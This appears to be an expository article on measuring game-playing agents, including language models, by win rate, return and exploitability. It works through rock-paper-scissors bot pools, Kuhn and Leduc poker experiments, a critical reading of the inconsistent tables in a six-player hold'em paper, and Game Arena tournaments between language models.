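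The result is now of historical interest, because the model is old and this set-up tests prediction more than strategy. It is still a good example of how the metrics differ, because the researchers tested four sizes of the same model. In the table below, "bots beaten" counts the bots against which the model's average score over ten runs was above zero.

| Chinchilla size | Bots beaten (of 43) | Return | Within-pool exploitability | Combined score |
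|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 23 | 110.1 | 323.0 | −212.9 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 177.2 | 174.7 | 2.5 |
| 7 billion | 29 | 198.6 | 165.4 | 33.2 |
| 70 billion | 28 | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

From 1 billion parameters upwards, the number of bots beaten declines only slightly, probably by chance, since several of the margins are only a few throws. Between 7 and 70 billion, return also barely changes, but within-pool exploitability falls by almost three-quarters because the largest model loses far less to the strongest bots. Iocainebot beat the 7-billion model by 149 throws and the 70-billion model by only 29.

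The return of 201 also depends heavily on which bots are in the pool. Two-thirds of it comes from six very predictable bots, each of which the model beat by more than 800 throws. Against the other 37, the model's average return was 79.

Chinchilla's lead over similar agents also depends on how return and exploitability are weighted. The best learner that had not trained against the bots, a regret-based algorithm, had a return of 164.8 and a within-pool exploitability of 16.3, for a combined score of 148.5. Chinchilla's combined score is about 7 points higher, but it would fall behind if exploitability counted 1.23 times as much as return.

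In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer but smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, which had a return of 193.2, a within-pool exploitability of 67.2 and a combined score of 126.0. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write whole programs for the game. The best of these had a return of 238.3, between those of Iocainebot and Phasenbott. The method with the lowest average exploitability (25.2) had an average return of only 50.5.

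In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own moves against 15 bots, playing 20 games of 300 throws against each. They compared the models with people who had faced the same bots and with an "oracle" that had access to each bot's rule. Against bots that follow a fixed pattern, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more throws than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. No model did clearly better than chance against the most complex of these bots. These win rates measure how well a model can predict its opponent's moves, but give little information about how predictable its own play is.

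### How far the pool underestimates exploitability

Within-pool exploitability is only a lower bound, as the previous section showed. To measure how loose it is, Lanctot and colleagues trained exploiters against each bot separately. They used two reinforcement-learning algorithms with four memory lengths each and kept the best of the eight results. The trained exploiters won an average of 420.3 throws per episode. The best opponent in the pool won an average of 316.1, or 75.2% as much. For most individual bots, this percentage was between 50% and 100%.

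The average of 75.2% makes the pool look slightly better than it is. Five of the bots, including Rockbot and Copybot, already lose almost every throw to some other bot, so a trained exploiter cannot do much better against them. Without those five, the average is at most 66%. The trained exploiters also give only a lower bound on exploitability, since better training might find more weaknesses.

Lanctot and colleagues considered the pool good enough for most of their comparisons because it needs far less computation. That may be reasonable for ranking bots of the same general kind, but it can fail badly for a new kind of agent, such as Chinchilla. Chinchilla's software always plays the move that beats the model's top prediction, so its play is deterministic. An opponent running the same model on the same history would know every move in advance and win all 1,000 throws. Chinchilla's true exploitability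 is therefore 1,000, compared with 45.8 within the pool. Adding this one opponent to the pool would lower Chinchilla's return from 201 to 174, but its combined score would fall from 155 to −826.

Even a random player can be exploited if its opponent can predict its random numbers. Nostradamus, a program submitted to the 1999 competition, reverse-engineered the random number generator and won every throw against the random player. Billings announced this when barring the program from the official event.

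Prompting can make a language model harder to predict. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompting method that helps models choose with specified probabilities. In 100-throw matches against ten strong pattern-seeking bots, a model using this method scored near zero on average, even though the bots could see all the earlier throws and the model could not. Random play is a good defence, but it also averages zero against Rockbot.

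Training an agent against the same bots used to test it can also inflate its return. When Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network against all 43 bots, its return reached 220. When they trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other ten, its return was only 120 to 130. Their best agent, PopRL, had a return of 258.0 and a within-pool exploitability of 11.0. It played some of its training games against a copy of itself, an idea inspired by the restricted Nash response. But it also trained against every bot in the test, so its return is not directly comparable with Chinchilla's.

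### Poker opponents inside and outside the training pool

*AlphaExploitem* applies a similar design to poker and keeps the two groups of opponents separate. The agent is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, not a language model. It receives the earlier hands of a 100-hand session as input, so it can adapt to its opponent. In training, it played earlier versions of itself and flawed, hand-coded opponents.

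The Kuhn experiments use seven hand-written opponents for training and seven others only for testing. The Leduc poker experiments use eight for training and twelve others for testing. Leduc has a six-card deck with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and there is a round of betting before and after a single shared card is dealt. The opponents include a "folder", a "maniac" that bets and raises too much, and the nit from the previous section. One of the unseen Leduc opponents plays its strong hands quietly and bets its weak ones. The researchers trained the agent on each game with eight seeds and averaged the results.

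The table below gives returns in chips per hand. The ceiling is what a best response would earn, averaged over the opponents in each pool. The "history hidden" column gives the same trained agent's return when it cannot see earlier hands.

| Opponents | Equilibrium play | Agent, history hidden | Agent | Ceiling | Agent's share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, in training | 0.079 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.406 | 94% |
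| Kuhn, unseen | 0.038 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.203 | 49% |
| Leduc, in training | 0.407 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.525 | 72% |
| Leduc, unseen | 0.535 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.920 | 60% |

The agent earned more than twice as much as equilibrium play in all four pools. Most of the advantage came from reading earlier hands, since hiding them cut its return by at least half.

Against an equilibrium player, the Leduc agent's return approached zero during training but did not quite reach it, so the agent makes few costly value mistakes. This return does not measure frequency mistakes, and *AlphaExploitem* does not report the agent's own exploitability. An agent that adapts to what it has seen might be vulnerable to an opponent that plays like a nit for 50 hands and then changes style. The experiments barely test this, because almost all the opponents play one fixed strategy throughout.

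### The share of best-response value captured

The last column of the table uses a measure that *AlphaExploitem* defines for each opponent $o$:

$$\text{share captured}=\frac{\text{agent's return against } o}{\text{return of a best response against } o}.$$

The denominator is the opponent's own exploitability. The share is 0 if the agent breaks even, 1 if no player could have won more, and negative if the agent loses.

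Raw returns are hard to compare across opponents because some can be exploited for much more than others. In Kuhn poker, for example, equilibrium play wins 0.144 chips per hand from the folder and 0.166 from an opponent that always bets its queens. A best response would win a full chip per hand from the folder but only 0.217 from the queen-bettor. Equilibrium play captures 14% of the available winnings against the folder, 76% against the queen-bettor and none against the nit.

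The agent also seems to generalise less well when its return is measured as a share of the ceiling. *AlphaExploitem* concludes that the agent exploits unseen opponents as well as familiar ones, and in Leduc its return was slightly higher against the unseen pool. But that pool is weaker, with a ceiling of 1.920 instead of 1.525, and the agent's share fell from 72% to 60%. In Kuhn, its share fell from 94% to 49%. The agent still clearly learned something that transfers to new opponents.

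These percentages divide one pool average by another, so the weakest opponents count most. *AlphaExploitem* instead calculates a share for each opponent and averages the shares, which gives every opponent equal weight. By that measure, the agent kept improving against unseen Kuhn opponents during training, while its average return against them looked flat.

The share becomes unreliable when an opponent can barely be exploited. One of the unseen Kuhn players is so close to equilibrium that its ceiling is 0.001 chips per hand, and the researchers exclude it from their averages because luck would dominate the result. For opponents that change style, the share also depends on how the ceiling is calculated. Another unseen Kuhn player alternates between maniac and folder every 50 hands, and the paper gives its ceiling as 0.333. A player who knew the schedule could win 0.25 chips per hand from the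 maniac and 1 from the folder, an average of 0.625. With that ceiling, the agent's share for the unseen Kuhn pool would be 41%.

Hennes and colleagues tested programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, using a pool of three bots: an equilibrium strategy computed with CFR+, a player that always calls, and one that folds to every bet. The best programs had a return of 49.3 chips per match and a within-pool exploitability of 4.4. The CFR+ strategy had a lower return, 39.8, but a within-pool exploitability of zero.

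The average return doesn't show that the programs did better than CFR+ against the player that always calls but worse against the player that always folds. A best response would win about 147 chips per match from the calling player. The programs won 110 (75%), and CFR+ won 62 (42%). From the folding player, the programs won only 42 of a possible 100, while CFR+ won 57. The programs' worst opponent was always the CFR+ strategy, and no opponent in the pool could have exploited a frequency mistake, so their within-pool exploitability of 4.4 reflects only value mistakes.

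### From small games to hold'em

An evaluator can compute the exact maximum winnings against a known bot only when the game is small. In hold'em, an evaluator can usually report the agent's return but not what share of the possible winnings that return represents. Writing a varied set of flawed opponents is also harder in a larger game, as *AlphaExploitem* acknowledges.

Repeating an experiment many times is practical only when the agent takes little compute to run. Lanctot and colleagues averaged 1,000 episodes for every pair of bots. Hennes and colleagues point out that a language model that predicts every throw needs 1,000 calls for a single episode, and the Chinchilla results average only ten runs per bot. Training the small poker network on one graphics processor took 4 hours per seed for Kuhn and 12 for Leduc, which made it practical to use eight seeds.

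Small games also leave out some of the decisions that matter most in no-limit hold'em. Kuhn and Leduc poker fix the size of every bet, so experiments with them cannot test whether an agent risks 200 big blinds to win a small pot. An agent could win most of the best-response value from every Leduc opponent and still make that mistake in no-limit hold'em.

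## A language model trained for long-term return at a mixed six-player table

In no-limit hold'em, an agent can win many small pots and lose all that money in a few large ones. Xia, Tian and colleagues report this pattern at a six-player table in *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (February 2026). They trained a language model for long-term return and compared it with other agents on win rate, return and exploitability. As in the Kuhn poker example, a different agent came first on each measure. But unlike the Kuhn results, many of the paper's numbers are inconsistent with each other.

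### The training method

Researchers often train game-playing agents by rewarding them for winning. Xia and colleagues argue that this ignores how an action affects later play. A bluff that fails, for example, may make opponents more willing to call the next one.

Xia and colleagues' method has two main parts. The first is a strategic reward model, which scores an action by its estimated long-run value rather than by who won the hand. The second is a learning rule based on forecasts. At each decision, the agent predicts the "strategic context", one of a fixed set of labels for the current situation. The system keeps a separate learner for each label, and the prediction determines which one acts. The system then updates the learner for the context that actually occurred. Xia and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the method's performance loss grows with the number of wrong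 predictions.

The language model first learns to imitate examples of play through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then undergoes reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which it produces several answers to the same situation and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The finished model is called ISO-LLM.

On hands not used in training, the reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with actual long-run returns, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.18 for a scorer based only on wins and losses.

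### Three metrics, three winners again

Xia and colleagues tested the agents over 10,000 hands, varying the seeds and the seating. One comparison agent used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm, and another used CFR. Three others were language models without poker training, all now well out of date.

| Agent | Win rate | Return (bb/100) | Reported exploitability (mbb/hand) |
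|---|---|---|---|
| ISO-LLM | 22% | **+15.8** | 5.2 |
| PPO | **25%** | +5.6 | 7.1 |
| CFR | 17% | +1.2 | **3.8** |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | −5.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | −6.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14% | −8.2 | 12.5 |

With six players, the average win rate is about 17%. PPO wins three more hands in every hundred than ISO-LLM but earns 10.2 fewer big blinds.

For comparison, the poker program Pluribus won about $480 per 100 hands, or 4.8 bb/100 at a $100 big blind, from elite professionals over 10,000 six-player hands, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*. ISO-LLM's return is more than three times as high, but its opponents were much weaker, so its return is not implausible in itself.

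Xia and colleagues attribute CFR's low return to equilibrium-style play, which does little to exploit flawed opponents. Agent 3 in the Kuhn example broke even for the same reason. But CFR has no guarantee against losing in a six-player game, so its result is weaker evidence about equilibrium play than a two-player result would be.

### Small pots and large pots

Xia and colleagues attribute PPO's results to myopic play, in which it wins many small pots but loses money in the hands where the most is at stake. Some of their sample hands show how this could happen. In one, a baseline model is first to act with a seven and a two, the worst starting hand in poker. It raises because it would win the blinds, worth 1.5 big blinds, if everyone else folded, whereas ISO-LLM folds.

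In another hand, the player holds two jacks, the flop is king, king, four, and an opponent has gone all-in. The pot is 502 chips and calling costs 445, so the player must win at least 47% of the time for a call to break even. The baseline model wrongly calculates that 33% is enough and argues for calling. ISO-LLM estimates its chance of winning at under 5% and folds. A losing call would cost 222.5 big blinds of 2 chips each, about what 148 successful steals of the blinds would earn.

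These hands illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs. The baseline gives its reasons in words, so it must be a language model, not the PPO agent. Xia and colleagues provide evidence about PPO itself by breaking down each agent's return by the betting round in which it was earned.

| Agent | Total (bb/100) | Before the flop | Flop | Turn | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO-LLM | +15.8 | +2.1 | +3.4 | +4.6 | +5.7 |
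| PPO | +5.6 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| SFT only | +3.1 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| CFR | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | −8.2 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2.4 | −2.8 |

Each row of the table splits an agent's total return across the four betting rounds. PPO makes 80% of its money before the turn, while ISO-LLM makes 65% on the turn and river, when pots are usually larger. PPO still makes a small profit on the turn and river.

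The evidence that PPO loses large pots comes from a second table, which groups hands by final pot size. Xia and colleagues report these results in big blinds per hand. The version below converts them to bb/100 and adds each agent's overall return.

| Agent | Under 5 bb | 5–20 bb | 20–50 bb | Over 50 bb | Overall return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO-LLM | +1.0 | +1.8 | +3.0 | +6.0 | +15.8 |
| PPO | +1.4 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −3.0 | +5.6 |
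| SFT only | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.5 | +3.1 |
| CFR | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.5 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −8.2 |

PPO's row has the expected pattern, with gains in small pots and losses in large ones, but the reported numbers can't all be correct. An agent's overall return is a weighted average of its returns in the four groups, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. In all five rows, it falls outside that range. ISO-LLM, for example, is listed at +15.8 overall, but its best group is +6.0.

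The entries do not seem to be contributions that should be added together, as in the table of betting rounds, because PPO's total would then be −1.2 instead of +5.6. A misplaced decimal point also seems unlikely. Making every entry ten times larger would bring all five totals within range, but CFR could then average +1.2 only if at least 90% of its hands ended in pots of more than 50 big blinds, while for ISO-LLM the share could be at most 12%. Agents playing the same game at similar tables would not differ that much.

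PPO trains a model to maximise whatever reward it receives, which could be chips or hands won, so its use is not evidence of myopic play either. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes head-to-head contests in which networks trained with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, beat opponents trained with methods from game theory.

### Strategic sacrifices

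Xia and colleagues also try to measure the opposite of myopic play. They define a "strategic sacrifice" as an action that a short-horizon evaluator rates as a loss but that leads to a positive long-term return.

| Agent | Actions that look like a loss | Share of these followed by a positive return | Reported gain (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO-LLM | 12.8% | 61.0% | +4.9 |
| PPO | 5.6% | 44.5% | +0.4 |
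| SFT only | 4.1% | 48.0% | +0.7 |
| CFR | 2.2% | 50.5% | +0.2 |

ISO-LLM takes such actions more than twice as often as PPO, and they account for almost a third of its return. But the measure depends heavily on the evaluator. In one of the paper's examples, ISO-LLM has missed a flush on the river. The pot is 50 big blinds, the opponent bets 25, and ISO-LLM raises to 75 as a bluff. It risks 75 to win 75, so the bluff makes money within that hand if the opponent folds more than half the time. An evaluator based only on the chance of winning a showdown would score the raise as a loss, so the measure could count an ordinary good bluff as long-term planning.

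A lucky mistake can also count as a sacrifice. A bad bluff, for example, counts if the opponent happens to fold, but not if the opponent calls. If the reported gain includes only the successes, it will be too high.

The study includes a similar experiment with the video game *Pokémon*, in which players choose moves for a team of creatures without seeing the opponent's choice. In one battle, the trained agent gave up one of its own creatures to remove the opponent's most dangerous one. The agent won 68% of its matches. A *Pokémon* match can only be won or lost, so this experiment can test planning ahead but not whether win rate and money disagree.

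### Changing the reward

Comparing PPO with ISO-LLM cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because the two agents differ in many other ways. An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and retest it, is more informative.

| Version of ISO-LLM | Win rate | Return (bb/100) | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 22% | +15.8 | |
| Win/loss reward instead of the strategic reward model | 21% | +6.8 | −9.0 |
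| No GRPO | 19% | +9.2 | −6.6 |
| No supervised fine-tuning | 12% | −2.1 | −17.9 |

Replacing the strategic reward with a simple win/loss reward cuts return by more than half but lowers win rate by only one percentage point. This is the study's best evidence that win rate can stay nearly the same when the quality of play changes a lot.

It is weaker evidence for myopic play. If a win/loss reward taught the model to chase pots at the expense of money, its win rate should have gone up. Instead it fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. The theory better fits the comparison between the version trained on wins and losses and the version without GRPO. The former wins more hands (21% against 19%) but makes less money (+6.8 against +9.2), although the difference in return is small and luck could explain it.

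Another set of ablations tests the context predictions. Plain GRPO returned +2.7 bb/100, and giving the model the predicted context as extra input raised this only to +3.1. Keeping separate learners and using the predictions to choose between them raised it to +6.3. With perfect knowledge of the context, the return was +6.8. Even this is less than half the +15.8 in the main table, so the two experiments must have used different set-ups.

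Xia and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the context information. ISO-LLM's return fell steadily, from +15.8 with no corruption to +10.4 when the information was corrupted 30% of the time and +2.1 at 70%. This suggests that the model's advantage depends on correct information about the situation. However, the paper seems to be an unfinished draft in places. Its description of a related experiment refers to a placeholder, "Figure X".

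### Different opponents

A return at a six-player table depends on who fills the other five seats, so Xia and colleagues tested ISO-LLM against several mixtures.

| Five opponents | ISO-LLM's return (bb/100) | Reported exploitability (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 PPO | +18.6 | 6.0 |
| 3 PPO, 2 SFT only | +16.2 | 5.8 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 2 PPO, 2 SFT only | +14.1 | 5.7 |
| 2 CFR, 3 PPO | +12.4 | 5.5 |
| 5 copies of ISO-LLM | +1.5 | 4.9 |

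ISO-LLM makes money against every mixture of other agents. Against five PPO players it wins 18.6 bb/100, so each of them loses an average of 3.7. PPO's return of +5.6 in the main table must therefore have come from easier opponents. The same PPO agent could have a positive or negative return depending on its opponents, which matters when comparing win rate with return.

Replacing CFR players with PPO players raises ISO-LLM's return, which makes sense if CFR is harder to exploit. Between the second and third rows, GPT-4o replaces one PPO player and ISO-LLM's return falls from 16.2 to 14.1. This is more surprising, because GPT-4o lost the most money in the main table. The other players might be winning the money GPT-4o loses, or the difference might be luck.

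The last row provides a check for luck. If six copies of the same agent play each other and rotate seats, each copy's true average return must be zero. ISO-LLM's reported return is +1.5, which is sampling error unless the copies differed in some way. The errors in the other rows could be larger.

### What the exploitability column cannot mean

Xia and colleagues do not say how they calculated exploitability, which nobody can compute exactly for a game this large. Lisý and Bowling estimated a lower bound on exploitability in two-player no-limit hold'em in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016). They found that leading programs of the time could lose several big blinds per hand, or thousands of mbb/hand. In ordinary matches, the top three programs differed by less than 24 mbb/hand. Xia and colleagues report values between 3.8 and 13.8 mbb/hand, which look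 much more like differences between players in a tournament than worst-case losses.

The main table is also inconsistent. GPT-4o lost 8.2 bb/100, which equals 82 mbb/hand, but its reported exploitability is only 12.5 mbb/hand. By the lower-bound argument from the Kuhn example, an agent's worst-case loss cannot be smaller than its average loss to any actual opponents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 54 mbb/hand with a reported exploitability of 11.2, and Llama-3.1-70B lost 68 with 13.8. The exploitability column therefore cannot measure how much the worst possible opponents could win from each agent.

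The table of mixtures also shows that the reported exploitability is not what a best response earns against five copies of the agent, another possible meaning of the term with more than two players. ISO-LLM earned 186 mbb/hand against five PPO players, and a best response would earn at least as much, but PPO's reported exploitability is 7.1. Even divided among the five PPO players, the loss is 37 mbb/hand each.

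ISO-LLM's exploitability also varies with its opponents, from 4.9 to 6.0. A fixed strategy has only one worst case, so its exploitability should be the same at every table. The column may measure something about the opponents, but the paper does not explain what.

These comparisons all assume that the measured returns are close to the true averages. If the agents' wins and losses were mostly luck, the exploitability figures could still be right, but the return column would be very unreliable. Either way, the table is not evidence that ISO-LLM is hard to exploit. Nor is it evidence that CFR is the least exploitable agent, although that might be true.

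### How certain the returns are

The main table has no error bars, and results at six-player tables can vary widely. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), which also tested language models at six-player tables, the best of six models won 31.8 ± 42.4 chips per hand over 5,000 hands. The big blind was 100 chips, so the figures are the same in bb/100. The ±42.4 seems to be the spread between ten tables of 500 hands each. With the same spread, a result from 10,000 hands would have a margin of error of about ±19 bb/100, nearly twice the gap between ISO-LLM and PPO. Even a two-player match of 10,000 hands with mirrored deals, in *SpinGPT* (2025), had a margin of ±7.24 bb/100.

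Win rate is much easier to measure than return, because every hand counts as either 0 or 1 and a single huge pot cannot distort the average. If PPO and ISO-LLM each played 10,000 hands, the margin of error on each win rate is less than one percentage point, so PPO's three-point lead is probably real. ISO-LLM's lead of 10.2 bb/100 in return could be much larger, much smaller or nonexistent.

It is also unclear whether the agents faced the same opponents. If the six agents in the main results table had played the same hands against each other, their returns would add up to zero, regardless of luck. They add up to +2.2, so at least some of the results must come from different hands, and an agent that faced weaker opponents would have had an advantage.

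### What survives

Agent 1 in Kuhn poker shows that an agent can win the most hands and still lose money. Across about 27 million hands of online poker, human players who won a larger share of their hands also tended to make less money. The relationship was strongest at small stakes, where players had more trouble weighing frequent small wins against occasional large losses. A PPO agent or a language model could easily develop the same habit, especially if its reward counted a stolen blind and a 500-chip pot as equal wins.

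Xia and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible, and the drop in return after they changed the reward is consistent with it. But their results do not establish how large the effect is, or that PPO's high win rate comes from myopic play. The pot-size table would have been the most direct evidence, but its numbers cannot be right.

Xia and colleagues promise to release the code for their poker environment once a venue accepts the paper. Complete records of the hands would be even more useful, because anyone could use them to recalculate the returns by pot size, add error bars and check who sat at each table. Measuring exploitability would still require a new experiment, with opponents trained specifically to beat each agent.

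## Tournaments between language models: winning matches and winning money

Game Arena, the source of the sample hand between GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, provides much firmer evidence than the six-player experiment. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play heads-up no-limit hold'em. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000 hands and 180,000 per model. The researchers dealt every sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped, which removes some of the luck, and published the full record. The models' returns add up to zero apart from rounding, unlike those in the six-player experiment.

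### What the format measures

Resetting both stacks to 100 big blinds after each hand gives every hand the same weight in the return. If chips carried over, a model that ran out of chips would have to drop out or buy in again, and the right way to play would depend on who had the shorter stack.

Because the models can read all the earlier hands in each 100-hand episode, return measures both how well a model plays against an unfamiliar opponent and how well it adapts. A model that folds too often may lose little at first but much more once its opponent adapts, so this format can penalize mistakes in how often a model takes an action. But the memory lasts only 100 hands, so return doesn't reflect the adaptation of a model that needs 300 hands to adjust to its opponent.

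Game Arena reveals the private cards after every hand, whereas a player who folds to a bluff at a real table usually never finds out. Excessive bluffing therefore becomes apparent sooner, and a model gains less from hiding its habits well.

The prompt instructs the models to maximise expected value, to start from equilibrium-style play, and to deviate when the opponent shows a weakness. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues worried that a model might otherwise protect its bankroll or play to entertain. The instruction to maximise expected value also matters for comparing the metrics, because a model that wins many matches but loses money has failed at the task it was given.

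### Money and match records

A match is presumably one 100-hand episode, which the model that finishes ahead wins. These four models show how differently match wins and money can turn out:

| Model | Return (bb/100) | Pairings in which it won most matches | Best and worst known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 9 of 9 | 76% and 57% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 7 of 9 | 42% against GPT-5.2 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 3 of 9 | 90% against GPT-5 mini |
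| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 2 of 9 | 65% against Gemini 3 Pro Preview |

GPT-5.2 comes first on both measures. The next two models, o3 and Grok 4, made almost the same amount of money, but o3 won most of its matches against each of seven opponents, while Grok 4 did so against only three. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute this to Grok 4 winning by large margins against the opponents that suited it.

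One opponent could account for most of Grok 4's return. A model's return is the average of its nine pairings, so Grok 4's pairwise returns add up to 244 bb/100. If GPT-5 mini lost 200 bb/100 to Grok 4, about twice GPT-5 mini's average loss across its opponents, Grok 4 would average only 5.5 bb/100 against the other eight. Anyone could check this from the published hands.

GPT-5 mini's losses also raise the other nine models' returns, which average +10.5. Those nine would average exactly zero if they played only each other. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's modest profit of +5.5 is therefore below their average.

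GPT-5 mini won most of its matches against both Gemini models and lost most of its matches against the other seven models. It may have made money from the Gemini models, in which case it lost more than 122 bb/100 on average to the other seven. Or its wins may have been small and its losses large.

The match records are also uncertain. If each pairing had 200 matches, the margin of error on a match win rate is up to 7 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's 65% against Gemini 3 Pro is clearly above half, but its 55% against Gemini 3 Flash is not. The lead o3 holds over Claude Opus 4.5, which won 48% of their matches, is also within the margin of error. Some of Grok 4's six missing pairings could be near-ties, since a count of pairings won treats a 49% win rate as a defeat.

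The public leaderboard has since added more models. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded that Claude Opus 4.6 entered in second place on 31 March with +31.9 bb/100. That is slightly more than o3's +29.7, but each new opponent changes the other models' returns, so returns from different versions of the leaderboard aren't directly comparable.

Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes a televised knockout between the top eight poker models in February 2026. In a knockout, a model advances by winning its match by any margin, and one bad match can eliminate it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues treat the brackets as publicity and base their analysis on the full set of pairings.

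### How an agent can win matches and lose money

Suppose an agent gains 0.3 big blinds in an ordinary hand, mostly by stealing blinds, but loses its whole stack of 100 big blinds once in every 200 hands on average. Over 100 hands, it gains about 30 big blinds and loses 50 on average, so its return is about −20 bb/100. But it has a 61% chance of getting through 100 hands without losing a stack, so it wins about 61% of 100-hand matches even though it loses money over the long run.

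Match win rate depends heavily on the length of the match. Over 1,000 hands, the same agent finishes ahead only if it loses no more than two stacks, which happens 12% of the time, yet its return is still −20. A match win rate therefore means little unless the match length is reported with it, while return per hand does not depend on how the evaluator divides the hands into matches.

GPT-5 mini's results against Gemini 3 Pro may have come from raising often against an opponent that often folded. GPT-5 mini raised 98% of the time when it was first to act from the small blind, and Gemini 3 Pro folded its big blind to 44% of the raises it faced, losing one big blind each time. A raise to 3 big blinds, the size GPT-5 mini chose in the sample hand, costs 2.5 more to win the 1.5 already in the pot. If the raiser gave up whenever the opponent continued, the opponent would have to fold more than 62.5%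 of the time for raising to do better than folding. At 44%, raising with every hand pays only if the raiser also plays reasonably well after a call.

### Aggression is not enough

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also counted what each model did before the flop. In the table, "opens" is how often a model raised when first to act from the small blind. The last two columns show how it responded to such a raise when it was in the big blind. It called the rest of the time.

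| Model | Return (95% interval) | Opens | Folds | Re-raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 (40 to 54) | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 (22 to 38) | 87% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 (15 to 39) | 95% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 (12 to 24) | 88% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 (6 to 20) | 89% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 (0 to 12) | 72% | 34% | 16% |
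| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 (−18 to −2) | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 (−19 to −11) | 53% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 (−27 to −10) | 84% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 (−103 to −87) | 98% | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5 mini opened the most hands and lost by far the most money. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between opening and return is only 0.26. Without GPT-5 mini, it is 0.73, so among the other nine, the models that opened more hands tended to earn more. This is only suggestive with so few models, but it fits ordinary poker advice, because a heads-up player who folds too much keeps losing blinds.

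o3 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning differ by less than four percentage points in how often they open, fold and re-raise, yet their returns differ by 49 bb/100. These rates don't show which hands a model raised, how much it bet, or what it did after the flop. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that play after the flop explains much of the difference in returns between models, and this comparison supports their view.

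Grok 4 re-raised far more than any other model, which makes pots bigger from the start. Its return also has the widest interval in the table, as expected for a model that plays more big pots.

### A game where hands have a fixed price

If all wins and losses were the same size, win rate and return could not disagree. The two-player version of Liar's Poker comes close to testing this. Each player holds some hidden digits, and players take turns bidding on how many of one digit all the players hold in total, such as "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. When all the others have challenged, the bidder may bid once more or stop, and then the players count the digits. A bidder who is correct wins 1 unit from each opponent, and one who is wrong loses 1 unit to each.

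With two players, every hand is worth plus or minus 1. An agent that wins a share $p$ of its hands therefore makes $100(2p-1)$ units per 100 hands. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained an agent called Solly on small versions of the game and reported both metrics:

| Game | Opponent | Hands | Hands won | Units per 100 hands (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
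| Two players, 3 digits each | GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | +19 ± 3 |
| Two players, 3 digits each | o3 | 1,000 | 55% | +9 ± 3 |
| Two players, 3 digits each | Expert humans | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 |
| Two players, 3 digits each | Agent trained to beat Solly | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 |
| Two players, 5 digits each | Expert humans | 100 | 55% | +10 ± 10 |
| Three players, 3 digits each | Two expert humans | 100 | 54% | +17 ± 15 |

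The two-player rows all follow the formula, apart from rounding, so the second metric adds no information there. It does add information with three players, because the bidder wins or loses 2 units and each challenger wins or loses 1. A player who wins 54% of hands could make anything from −38 units per 100 hands (if it wins only as a challenger and loses only as the bidder) to +62 (if the reverse is true). Solly made 17, so its wins must have been worth more on average than its losses.

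Solly's results against humans are weak evidence of whether it plays better or worse than they do. Dewey and colleagues describe its play as elite human level, but with 100 hands per game, the standard error is as large as most of the results, and the researchers could not rule out luck in the three-player result.

No-limit hold'em sits at the other extreme, where the largest possible loss in a Game Arena hand is 200 times the small blind.

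### Human players

The online poker data mentioned in the previous section come from a study by Kyle Siler, a sociologist then at Cornell University. Hard-Boiled Poker's *An Academic Approach to Poker (Gets Dumbed Down)* (2010) describes the study, which covered around 295,000 players of six-player no-limit hold'em at three stakes levels. Besides the link between winning more hands and making less money, Siler found that tight-aggressive play had the best return at every level. Loose-aggressive players were over-represented among both the biggest winners and the biggest losers.

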